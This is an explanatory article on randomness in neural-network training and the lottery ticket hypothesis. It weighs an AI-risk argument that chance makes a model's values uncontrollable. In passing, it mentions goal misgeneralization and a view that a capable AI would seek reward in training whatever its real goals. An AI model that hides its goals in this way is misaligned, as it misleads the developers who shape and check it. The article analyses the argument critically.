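# The lottery ticket hypothesis and whether random noise in neural-network training makes the outcome unpredictable

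## Random choices in training and the argument built on them

Artificial neural networks are the mathematical functions behind image classifiers, chatbots and most other modern AI systems. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The output depends on the network's weights, a long list of adjustable numbers. A training program sets the weights to random values and then adjusts them using example data, which it usually takes in random order, so two runs of the same program on the same data normally end with different weights. The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin put forward in 2018, is that a large network contains small subnetworks whose random starting weights happen to suit them for training. The same randomness is also the basis of an argument about AI risk, which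 is that if chance determines which network training produces, it also determines what an AI system will pursue, and the system's developers can neither foresee nor control this.

### Gradient descent

We write $\theta$ for the full list of weights. A small network has thousands of them and a large language model has billions or more. To improve them, the training program needs a measure of how badly the network is doing, called the loss. For one example with input $x$ and correct output $y$, the loss $\ell(x, y; \theta)$ is small when the network's output is close to $y$ and large when it is far off. For a language model, $x$ is a stretch of text and $y$ is the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The loss is high if the model gave that token a low probability.

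The gradient of the loss, $\nabla\ell$, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, so moving every weight a short distance against its entry lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset before every move would be very slow. The program instead takes a small group of examples, a mini-batch, averages their gradients and makes one step:

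$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta_t)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $b$ is the number of examples in the mini-batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. Common optimisers follow the same outline but add refinements such as momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. A full pass through the data is called an epoch.

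Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, treat a whole run as one operation repeated many times. If $F$ stands for a single step, the final weights after $N$ steps are

$$\theta_N = F(\ldots F(F(\theta_0;\, \xi_1);\, \xi_2) \ldots;\, \xi_N)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the list of starting weights and $\xi_t$ stands for everything random that happens at step $t$. Chance can therefore enter through $\theta_0$, the initialisation, or through the $\xi$ terms, which together make up the training noise. Given both, the rest is arithmetic.

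### Where chance enters a run

The initial weights have to be random because, if all the neurons in a layer started with the same weights, they would receive identical gradients and remain identical throughout training. The program usually draws each weight from a bell curve centred on zero, with a width that depends on how many inputs the layer has.

The program also shuffles the training examples, so each run groups them into different mini-batches and takes slightly different steps. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the usual reason for reshuffling before every epoch, which is to keep the order of the data from influencing the result. Image training often adds data augmentation, which randomly alters the images, for example by cropping or mirroring them, so that the network learns to treat a cat facing left and a cat facing right alike. Many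 setups also use dropout, which sets the outputs of some randomly chosen neurons to zero at each step to discourage the network from memorising quirks of the training data.

The last source of randomness is the order in which a computer adds numbers, which is easy to overlook because no programmer chose to make it random. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after almost every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most training, splits a long sum into thousands of parts, and the order in which it combines them can vary between runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the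 Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report on its model of that name, identifies this varying order as the typical cause of non-determinism in training. The effect on a single operation is tiny. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in one test.

The list of random choices is slightly different for chatbots, because their training has two parts. Pretraining is the long first stage on general data, mostly text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including whether it answers politely, which requests it refuses, and how it goes about a task. Post-training starts from the pretrained weights, so two post-training runs on the same pretrained model normally start out identical and differ only because of training noise. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model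 generates answers and the program strengthens those that score well. This adds another source of noise, because the model picks the tokens of its answers partly at random.

### What a seed fixes

A computer usually gets its random numbers from a generator, a routine that turns one starting number, the random seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same generator with the same seed gives the same sequence, and so the same starting weights, shuffles, crops and dropout choices. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained groups of language models that were identical except for the seed, which set the data order and the initialisation.

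Researchers can also give each source of randomness its own seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used separate seeds for initialisation, data order and augmentation. Varying one seed while holding the other two constant isolates the effect of that source. If only the order seed changes, for instance, every network is trained on the same altered images but in a different sequence. With all three seeds held constant, repeated runs in that setup always produced the same network.

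That does not happen everywhere, because a seed does not control rounding. Summers and Dinneen note that researchers can only switch this noise on or off, and in the GPU library they tested, switching it off reduced speed by about 15%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that two runs with all other randomness held equal gave identical answers on an ordinary processor (CPU), but on a GPU their weights diverged within 100 steps. The switch is easier to find in today's software. The *Reproducibility* page (2026) in the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, explains how to force deterministic operations. It also warns that identical seeds may give different results on a CPU and a GPU, and that no setting guarantees the same results across releases or platforms.

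Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducible if it gives the same result on any machine, down to the last bit. Using the same seed doesn't guarantee reproducibility, because a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU have different random number generators and turn that seed into three different sequences. The data order can also change, because conventional data loaders produce different batches when the number of machines sharing the work changes. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, compared training runs of a language model on two GPUs and on four, with everything else equal. Repeating the two-GPU run gave identical results, bit for bit, but moving to four GPUs changed the loss during training.

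Developers can avoid most of this variation if they accept slower training. Rhyner and colleagues list one existing system that makes runs repeatable on a fixed setup and takes about 2% more time. Their own method also gives identical results across chip makers and different ways of splitting the work, but it lengthens a training step by 11.8 to 60.5% at the larger input sizes they tried. They report that the approach in *OPEN-1B* takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic training operations with minimal overhead, so exact repetition is not limited to small academic experiments.

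### What it means for two runs to differ

"The two runs came out differently" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about randomness comes from sliding between them.

The most literal way to compare two networks is by their weights, for example by measuring the distance $\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$ between them, but this can badly overstate the difference. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Kwok and colleagues therefore measure differences in function separately from distance in weights.

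At the other extreme, an average score, such as the share of test images a network labels correctly, can hide differences between networks. Two networks that each get 90% right may fail on the same tenth of the images or on two separate tenths, and in the second case they disagree on 20% of the test. Researchers therefore compare the networks' answers input by input. The share of inputs on which two trained networks give different answers is called their churn.

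Test inputs usually come from the same source as the training data, though, so two networks with little churn on them may still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Consider an agent (a program that chooses actions) that must reach an object in a maze. If the object always has the same colour and shape during training, then "go to that colour" and "go to that shape" earn the same reward. The two rules can be told apart only in a new maze, with the colour in one corner and the shape in another. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* uses such a test and infers an agent's preference from the object it heads for.

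Here, a model's values are the stable tendencies in what it chooses, refuses and pursues across situations, including new ones. This definition covers only behaviour and leaves open whether the model has feelings or desires. A tendency to refuse a certain request however the user phrases it would count as a value, but a single strange reply would not, because the same model may answer differently on the next attempt.

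A weakness of a behavioural definition is that testers can try only the situations they can set up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares press this point in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to their book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. They argue that what matters is which mechanisms produce a chatbot's good behaviour and what those mechanisms would lead to in a far more intelligent system. The words "including new ones" bring such cases under the definition but do not make them easier to test.

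### Predicting and steering

Suppose that two runs do differ in some respect that matters. It is then worth separating three questions.

To predict a single run, someone would have to use the code, the data and the seed to state, before training, what the finished model will do. Running the program twice on a deterministic setup is not prediction, because the developer learns the outcome only by training the model.

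A forecast can also be about the proportions of outcomes over many runs, for instance that 70 of 100 seeds will give a model that refuses some request. These proportions may be predictable even where single runs are not. Stochastic Lifestyle's *How chaotic is chaos*, a blog post about simulating chaotic systems, explains that a computed path soon departs from the true one but still traces out the region in which all the paths lie. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) makes the related point that some facts about human behaviour are predictable long in advance, even if chaotic processes occur in people at every scale.

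Steering means deliberately changing the spread of outcomes across seeds. If a change to the training data raises the number of models that refuse from 70 in 100 to 99, the developer has steered the outcome, even without being able to say which seed will produce the exception. Loading a die similarly makes one number more likely without making each roll predictable. How reassuring this is depends on the stakes and the number of models trained. A company that trains one very expensive model gets only one draw, and if the bad outcome is severe enough, even a one in a hundred chance of it may be too high.

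### The argument in four steps

Stated in full, the argument from randomness to uncontrollable values runs as follows.

1. Tiny random differences between runs change which solution training reaches.
2. Those solutions behave differently.
3. The differences extend to values.
4. So developers can neither predict nor steer a model's values.

Yudkowsky and Soares come near to it in their book, where they suggest that the preferences of a powerful AI might be chaotic enough for two attempts at making it to give different results. If Anyone Builds It fills in the middle of the argument with the example of an AI that people train to paint a barn red. It might end up with a preference for smooth arm movements, for approving looks or for bright colours, and any of these would get the barn painted. The name for this situation is underspecification: many different learned rules satisfy the training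 setup equally well. Nothing in the barn example depends on seeds, however. Underspecification leaves room for several sets of values, and it takes the claim about tiny random differences to make the choice among them a matter of luck. (There are other roads to a similar conclusion. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* reaches it on the ground that a capable system would seek high reward in training whatever its goals were, so that training could not select among them.)

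Each step is a stronger claim than the one before it. Two solutions with different weights may compute nearly the same function, in which case step 2 fails. Or they may behave differently only on blurry photographs and borderline questions, which would not support step 3. For step 4, a model's values are entirely unpredictable only if the spread over many runs is unpredictable as well as the single run, and they are impossible to steer only if no available change to the data or the training method can reliably shift that spread. The argument also involves path dependence, the degree to which a model's final behaviour depends on the details of its training and on what it learned early, because a small random difference could have lasting effects only if later training did not erase it.

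The lottery ticket hypothesis enters the argument at step 1, usually through a popular summary. *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, by johnswentworth, follows Daniel Kokotajlo's description, in which a randomly initialised network already contains a subnetwork that is decent at the task, and training strengthens that subnetwork while damping down the others. The initial subnetworks are the lottery tickets, and training selects the best one. A different seed gives different subnetworks, so it seems to follow that chance has picked the solution before training begins.

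A network with $n$ weights has $2^n$ possible subnetworks, because each weight can be kept or removed. That is more than a million for 20 weights, and the number doubles with every weight added. Facebook AI's *Understanding the generalization of lottery tickets in neural networks* gives this growth as the reason a larger network is more likely to contain a lucky one. But if a large network almost certainly contains a good ticket, luck matters less to whether training succeeds, even if it still determines which ticket wins.

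The popular summary also goes beyond the hypothesis. The survey post *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis* separates the claim that subnetworks with fortunate starting weights exist from the stronger conjecture that gradient descent finds and reinforces them. Only the conjecture describes an ordinary training run. Even if the conjecture is true, step 1 holds only if different winning tickets (subnetworks that can match the full network when trained alone from their original weights) lead to different solutions.

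## The lottery ticket hypothesis and the experiment behind it

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero and keeping them there. Engineers usually prune after training, so that the finished network needs less memory and computation, and they can often remove more than 90% of the weights without hurting accuracy. Training the small network from the start would save computation during training as well, but until 2018, pruned networks trained from fresh random weights had mostly learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that some pruned networks train well from the start if each remaining weight is reset to the exact random value it had before the large network was trained.

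### What the hypothesis claims

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone from those same weights, matches the large network's test accuracy in no more training steps than the large network takes.

To make this exact, let $f(x;\theta)$ be the full network and $\theta_0$ its starting weights. A mask $m$ is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. The product $m \odot \theta_0$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a weight with a 0 in the mask disappears and a weight with a 1 keeps its starting value. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out validation data at step $j$, with test accuracy $a$. Now train only the subnetwork $f(x; m \odot \theta_0)$, keeping the removed weights at zero, and call the corresponding numbers $j'$ and $a'$. According to the hypothesis,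 there is a mask for which

$$\lVert m \rVert_0 \ll |\theta|, \qquad a' \ge a, \qquad j' \le j$$

Here $\lVert m \rVert_0$ is the number of ones in the mask and $|\theta|$ is the number of weights in the full network. The subnetwork must be far smaller than the full network, at least as accurate, and at least as quick to train. Without the size condition, the claim would be trivial, because a mask of all ones satisfies the other two conditions.

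The hypothesis is only that such a mask exists, and it provides no way to find the mask before training. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that gradient descent seeks out such a subnetwork. This stronger claim is behind the popular summary, but they labelled it untested.

### Finding a ticket

Nobody can try all $2^n$ masks of a network with $n$ weights. Frankle and Carbin instead work backwards from a trained network, with a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

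1. Draw random starting weights $\theta_0$ and keep a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Rank the surviving weights by absolute size and set the mask to 0 for the smallest 20%.
4. Reset every other surviving weight to its value in $\theta_0$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is small enough, then train what is left and compare it with the full network.

Suppose a toy network has five weights that start at 0.3, −0.1, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.05, and end training at 0.9, −0.02, 0.2, −1.1 and 0.6. The second weight has the smallest magnitude after training, so one round of pruning gives the mask (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), and the next round starts from 0.3, 0, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.05. The fifth weight survives despite its small starting value because pruning considers only magnitude after training. The procedure discards the trained values, so the ticket keeps only the mask from the trained network.

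Each round keeps 80% of the weights left by the previous one, so the fraction remaining after $n$ rounds is $0.8^n$. That is 64% after two rounds, 51% after three, 33% after five, about 11% after ten and just over 1% after twenty. Each round requires a full training run. A ticket with 11% of the weights takes ten runs to find and an eleventh to test, so the procedure does not save computation. Frankle and Carbin also tried removing all the unwanted weights at once. This finds tickets too, but the repeated version finds smaller ones.

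### The original experiments

Their smallest test case was LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The full network labels about 98% of the test images correctly. Pruning at first made its tickets better. With 21.1% of the weights left, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network, and with 13.5% left its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher. It fell back to the full network's level only at 3.6%, which is fewer than 10,000 weights. (These percentages are slightly above $0.8^n$ because Frankle and Carbin pruned the output layer at half the usual rate.)

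They then tested three convolutional networks, which scan images for local patterns, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks had 4.3, 2.4 and 1.7 million weights. At their best, the tickets reached their lowest validation loss 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and gained 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points of test accuracy. Tickets from all three networks stayed more accurate than the full networks until only about 2% of the weights remained.

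In the decisive control, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask, drew fresh random starting weights from the usual distribution, and trained again. They did this three times for each ticket. With 21% of LeNet's weights left, the ticket with its original starting weights reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as the networks with fresh weights and was half a percentage point more accurate. The networks with fresh weights began to drop below the full network's accuracy at 21.1% of its size, whereas the tickets didn't until 2.9%.

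On CIFAR-10, the fresh weights also slowed learning more and more as pruning went on. In two of the three convolutional networks, accuracy initially held steady or rose, which suggested that the mask might help on its own. But in a further comparison on the convolutional networks, fresh weights did no better under the ticket's mask than under a random mask of the same size. On LeNet, the ticket's mask did beat a random one. Frankle and Carbin guess that this is because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, which makes connections from some parts of the image more useful than others.

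### How much of this is luck

The control uses a new draw of weights with the old mask. That mask came out of a training run that began at $\theta_0$, so it fits $\theta_0$ and not the new weights. The control therefore doesn't show that the original weights were unusually lucky or that most seeds would have failed to produce a ticket. Finding out whether the new draw has its own ticket requires running the whole procedure on it. Frankle and Carbin repeated their experiments over several trials and consistently found tickets in these small networks.

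Whether a particular subnetwork wins therefore depends on luck. A new seed would change which one wins, but the network contains so many subnetworks that, on this evidence, it would rarely be left without a winner.

Frankle and Carbin found that in LeNet, the weights that ended up in the winning ticket moved further during training than the rest, mostly away from zero. The winning weights therefore did not start unusually close to their final values. Part of the difference in movement may come from the method, since pruning by size favours weights that grow.

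The starting values do not have to be exact. Adding random noise half as wide as the original distribution of weights barely changed the ticket's accuracy, and even with noise three times as wide as that distribution, the ticket still did better than it did with fresh random weights. So a ticket can still train well after quite a lot of disturbance, but the experiment did not test whether it ends up giving the same answers as the undisturbed ticket.

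### The dispute over training from scratch

In the same year, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, came to nearly the opposite view of starting weights. They pruned large image networks by several methods, then compared fine-tuning the remaining network from its trained weights with training it again from new random weights.

Most of the methods remove whole channels (groups of weights that each detect one pattern) or larger blocks. For these methods, training the pruned network from fresh weights worked as well as fine-tuning or better. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, one pruned version of ResNet-34 reached 72.77% accuracy from fresh weights and 72.56% after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues concluded that such pruning is useful because it finds a good shape for the network, and that the weights the small network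 inherits hardly matter.

They were more cautious in their conclusions about removing individual weights, as iterative magnitude pruning does. Pruned networks trained from fresh weights mostly matched fine-tuned ones on the small CIFAR images, but not on ImageNet. With 60% of its convolutional weights removed, ResNet-50 reached 76.09% accuracy after fine-tuning and 74.91% from fresh weights, even with extra training. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also reported that fine-tuning generally beats training from scratch, by a wide margin on ImageNet.

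None of that tests the lottery ticket hypothesis directly, because fine-tuning uses trained weights and a ticket uses the original random ones. So Liu and colleagues also ran Frankle and Carbin's control, at two learning rates. They removed 80% of the weights from VGG-16, another image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the network reached 92.75% accuracy from its original starting weights and 92.07% from new random ones. At 0.1, the usual choice for such networks, the accuracies were 93.74% and 93.72%. The original weights had an advantage only at the lower learning rate, where accuracy was lower with either set of weights.

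Frankle and Carbin replied that the two groups had pruned by different amounts. They confirmed that VGG-19, a larger network in the same family, can lose up to 80% of its weights and still train to full accuracy from fresh random weights. Beyond 80%, networks with fresh weights lost accuracy, but Frankle and Carbin could still find winning tickets with up to 98.5% of the weights removed. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison and got much the same result. It also reported that a network with 75 times fewer weights lost accuracy after much less pruning when trained from fresh weights, presumably because it had fewer weights to spare.

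However, the amount of pruning can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also removed 95% of VGG-16's weights at the higher learning rate, and the original weights still did not clearly beat fresh ones (93.18% against 93.05% accuracy). The replies relied on warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from zero over the first several thousand steps. Without warm-up, Frankle and Carbin had also failed to find tickets in VGG-19 at a learning rate of 0.1, where the original weights did no better than fresh ones.

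The two sides disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. The original starting weights help when pruning is extreme and training begins with small steps. Their advantage disappears when training begins with large steps, which removes the best evidence that a pruned network succeeds because of its initialisation.

### Larger networks and rewinding

The same problem was worse on larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues reported in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), the paper that replaced *Stabilizing*, that resetting ResNet-50 to its original weights gave a subnetwork hardly better than a random one. The table compares test accuracies, in per cent, for subnetworks of equal size within each row. The subnetworks keep 3.5% of the weights in the first row and 1.5% in the two VGG-16 rows.

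| Network and data | Full network | Ticket's mask, original weights | Ticket's mask, fresh weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| VGG-16 with warm-up, CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 |

LeNet and VGG-16 with warmup behave as the hypothesis predicts. In the other two rows, the original weights barely help, and the supposed ticket scores more than two points below the full network.

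*Stabilizing* introduced a repair called rewinding. The program trains the full network for a small number of steps $k$ and saves the weights, $W_k$. It then trains to the end and prunes as before, but resets the surviving weights to $W_k$ instead of $W_0$, their values before any training. The revised hypothesis is that if the full network reaches accuracy $a^*$ in $T^*$ steps, there is some $k$ much smaller than $T^*$, and a small mask $m$, such that $m \odot W_k$ reaches at least $a^*$ in no more than $T^* - k$ further steps.

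Only a little training is needed before the rewind point. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, 100 steps (about a seventh of one pass through the data) were enough. On ImageNet, Frankle and colleagues removed 70% of ResNet-50's weights without losing accuracy by rewinding the remaining weights to their values at epoch 4 of 90. With repeated pruning and rewinding to epoch 6, they could remove 80%. Subnetworks that were reset to step 0 or given new random weights lost accuracy as soon as any weights were removed.

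Their explanation is that a small subnetwork is especially sensitive to noise in its first steps, when a large learning rate can turn one misstep into a lasting error. Warm-up makes those steps smaller, and rewinding skips them. (In the later paper they tied success to whether a subnetwork reaches the same region of solutions under different training noise.)

Rewinding preserves a useful version of the hypothesis but weakens its claim about lucky initial weights. The weights $W_k$ are no longer purely random, because training has already partly adjusted them to the data. They depend on the order of the first training examples as well as on the initialisation. For ResNet-50, the experiments do not support the claim that an equally good subnetwork exists before training. Frankle and colleagues point out that one could still exist, since iterative magnitude pruning may fail to find it.

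In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) repeated the original procedure on three image networks, resetting the remaining weights to their initial values in each of twenty rounds of pruning. They tested ordinary versions and Bayesian ones, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number. VGG-11 kept its full accuracy until about 90% of its weights were gone, while ResNet-18's accuracy declined gradually. They conclude that tickets exist in both ordinary and Bayesian networks, but that models differ in how much they depend on the mask and how much on the starting weights.

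### What in a ticket matters

If the exact starting values are not essential, some coarser property of them must explain why the small networks train well. To find it, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, replaced the starting weights with new random values, with the old values shuffled within each layer, or with a constant of fixed size, positive or negative. All three versions trained worse than the original ticket. But when each new value had the same sign as the weight it replaced, all three trained much better, and the constants did about as well as the original weights.

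So for these networks, the success of an initialisation depends largely on the signs of its weights. About half of a fresh set of random weights will have the wrong sign, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that training does not easily change a weight's sign. The importance of signs may also explain why tickets tolerate noise so well. The weights that survive pruning tend to start out larger than average in most layers, and moderate noise seldom flips the sign of a large weight.

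Zhou and colleagues' experiments on the removed weights further suggest that a ticket depends less on luck. Holding those weights at their random starting values, instead of at zero, generally gave worse networks. The reason seems to be that pruning mostly removes weights that were heading towards zero anyway, so applying the mask does part of the training in advance. In the extreme case, a good mask makes an untrained network perform far better than chance. The mask comes from a finished training run, so it carries information about how the weights changed during that run. Zhou and colleagues tested only small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they left open whether the results about signs extend to deeper ones.

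It is hard to see what these signs do in an ordinary network. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained networks simple enough to read, most of them with 16 or 32 hidden neurons. The networks had to evaluate a logical formula that is true if at least one of several groups has all four of its inputs on. After training, the neurons' responses show recognisable patterns of signs, or codes. A neuron that pushes the output towards "true" responds positively to all four inputs of a group, and a neuron that pushes it towards "false" responds positively to one and negatively to the other three. A neuron's distance from a finished code is the number of its four signs that are currently wrong.

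Bebchuk and Shavit compared a ticket that kept half of the first layer's weights with a random mask of the same size. Before training, 37% of places in both were near-codes, meaning they had at most one wrong sign. But of the places where the finished network would have a code, 69% were already near-codes in the ticket, compared with 55% under the random mask. Rewinding the ticket to epoch 10 raised the 69% to 79%. After training, the ticket reached 76.7% accuracy, close to the full network's 77.1%, while the random mask reached 73.6%.

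In this setting, tickets start near their final features. This is consistent with Frankle and Carbin's finding that winning weights move further from their starting values than other weights do, because a weight can grow to many times its starting size without changing sign. A feature can have the right signs long before it is strong enough to be useful.

Some promising near-codes did not develop into codes during training, especially on neurons that already had many others competing for space. Training also often rebuilt a code on a different neuron from the one that had carried it in the full network. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of features but does not fix which neuron will carry each one. They are cautious about generalizing the result, which they present as an account of small networks that compute logical formulas and compare to curing cancer in mice.

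### Moving a mask to a new initialisation

Frankle and Carbin's control result has another possible explanation if the same feature can form on different neurons. Suppose one training run builds a detector for vertical edges on its seventh neuron, and a run with another seed builds the same detector on its thirty-first. A mask from the first run keeps the connections of neuron seven, which may do something else in the second network. The mask would then fail because the neurons are in a different order, even if the second network could use the same structure.

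Adnan, Jain and colleagues tested this idea in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025). They trained two full networks, A and B, from different starting weights, and found a mask for A by iterative pruning. They then paired the neurons of A and B whose outputs on the training images were most alike, and reordered A's mask to match. Finally, they rewound B to an early epoch, applied the reordered mask and trained the subnetwork. The table gives test accuracies, in per cent, with 90% of the weights removed and all networks rewound to epoch 25.

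| Network and data | A with its own mask | B with A's mask, reordered | B with A's mask, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 88.8 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 95.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.7 | 66.4 | 64.8 |

Reordering the mask removes nearly all of the disadvantage of starting from new random weights in the very wide network, a little under half in the ordinary ResNet-20, and about a quarter on ImageNet. Some of the remaining gap may come from bad pairing of neurons, because the pairing method is approximate and works better in wide networks, and Adnan and colleagues used only a small part of the ImageNet data for it. It is too early to say that any mask would transfer if the pairing were perfect. The method also doesn't save any computation, since both networks must be fully trained first.

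Reordering the mask hardly helped without rewinding. When the ordinary ResNet-20 restarted from its initial random weights, it reached 88.6% accuracy with the reordered mask and 88.5% with the unchanged one. If the initialisation alone determined which neuron would do which job, one would expect the reordered mask to help there too. The first epochs may determine much of this, or a heavily pruned network may be unable to use the right mask until its weights have had some training.

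Step 1 of the argument from randomness requires different tickets to lead to different solutions, and Adnan and colleagues also measured how much those solutions differ. They trained one CIFAR-10 ticket five times, with the same mask and starting weights but a different data order, and the resulting networks disagreed with one another on 3.5% of the test images. Networks trained from five tickets found separately from different seeds disagreed on 9.3%, although their average accuracy was almost the same. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, the figures were 11.7% and 25.9%.

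Different tickets therefore produce networks that give different answers, and the choice of ticket matters more here than the noise that follows it. But the mask does not cause the difference. Five networks that shared one mask, reordered to suit five different starts, disagreed on 10.7% of the CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than the five separate tickets did. Some of that disagreement may reflect their accuracy, which was 1.7 points lower than that of the separate tickets.

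## Stronger claims that go by the same name

The subnetworks in Frankle and Carbin's experiment must still be trained to be useful. Two stronger claims are often also called the lottery ticket hypothesis, and the idea that chance determines the solution before training begins depends on them.

The original hypothesis is that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that trains well on its own. Frankle later narrowed this, in a doctoral thesis, to subnetworks that exist from an early point in training, which fits the results on rewinding. The selection conjecture holds that when the whole network is trained as usual, gradient descent works by finding a promising subnetwork and strengthening it. The strong lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large enough random network already contains a subnetwork that does the task without any training of its weights, so deleting the other weights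 is enough to get a working network.

None of these claims implies the others. A subnetwork can train well even if it is useless before training, and gradient descent may never use a subnetwork that already does the task.

### Searching for a mask instead of training

Zhou and colleagues had found masks that took an untrained network to 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, got much further with a search method called edge-popup. Every weight keeps its random starting value throughout and also gets a score. To process an image, the program uses only the weights with the highest scores in each layer, say the top 30%, and treats the rest as zero. It then applies gradient descent to the scores. For a weight $w_{uv}$ that connects neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, the score $s_{uv}$ changes by

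$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I_v} \, Z_u \, w_{uv}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $Z_u$ is the output of neuron $u$, and $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial I_v$ is the rate at which the loss rises with the input to neuron $v$. The score therefore rises if the weight pushes $v$'s input in the direction that lowers the loss. The scores of deleted weights also keep changing, so a deleted weight can return to the subnetwork later.

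On ImageNet, the search found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights inside a random Wide ResNet-50, which has 69 million. The subnetwork labelled 73.3% of the images correctly, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. Training all the weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%, so the mask does not entirely replace training. On the easier CIFAR-10, a mask that kept half the weights of a sufficiently wide random network did as well as training the whole network.

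The 73.3% accuracy came from a network in which all the weights in a layer had the same size and only their signs were random. Weights drawn from a bell curve gave 67.95%. Ramanujan and colleagues left the weights untrained but trained the mask, adjusting one score per weight over 100 passes through more than a million labelled photographs.

Later methods find smaller subnetworks. In *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026) give each frozen weight a gate that can take any value from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The search adds random noise to the gates, which lets closed ones reopen, and penalises the expected number of open gates. At the end, every gate is rounded to 0 or 1. In a random Wide ResNet-50, this reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90.5% of the weights removed, while edge-popup had reached the same accuracy with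 50% removed. The method also works on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. One of these, Swin-T, reached 80% with half its weights removed, compared with 87.26% for a fully trained version. These scores are well below what ordinary training can reach on the same images.

### Why a large random network contains every small one

Ramanujan and colleagues gave an informal reason to expect such subnetworks. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of being good enough, and there are $S$ subnetworks, the chance that none is good enough is roughly $(1-q)^S$. Since $S$ doubles with every weight added, this chance soon becomes negligible. The argument is loose because subnetworks share weights and so are not independent.

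*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a theorem. For any target network with bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network with twice the depth contains, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a subnetwork whose output is within $\varepsilon$ of the target's for every input up to a fixed size. The subnetwork needs only a constant factor more weights than the target.

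The proof approximates the target network one weight at a time. To imitate a weight of 0.37, it searches many random connections for one close to 0.37 and deletes the others. The construction needs extra depth because neurons output zero for any negative input, so it has to carry the positive and negative parts of a signal separately and recombine them in the next layer. The method's weakness is the number of connections it needs. Finding a random number within $\varepsilon$ of the target takes about $1/\varepsilon$ tries, so each further decimal place of precision requires ten times as many connections.

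Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, cut the cost by adding random numbers together. Suppose the target weight is again 0.37 and the random network offers five parallel paths between the same two neurons, with weights

$$0.83, \quad -0.29, \quad 0.54, \quad -0.62, \quad 0.15$$

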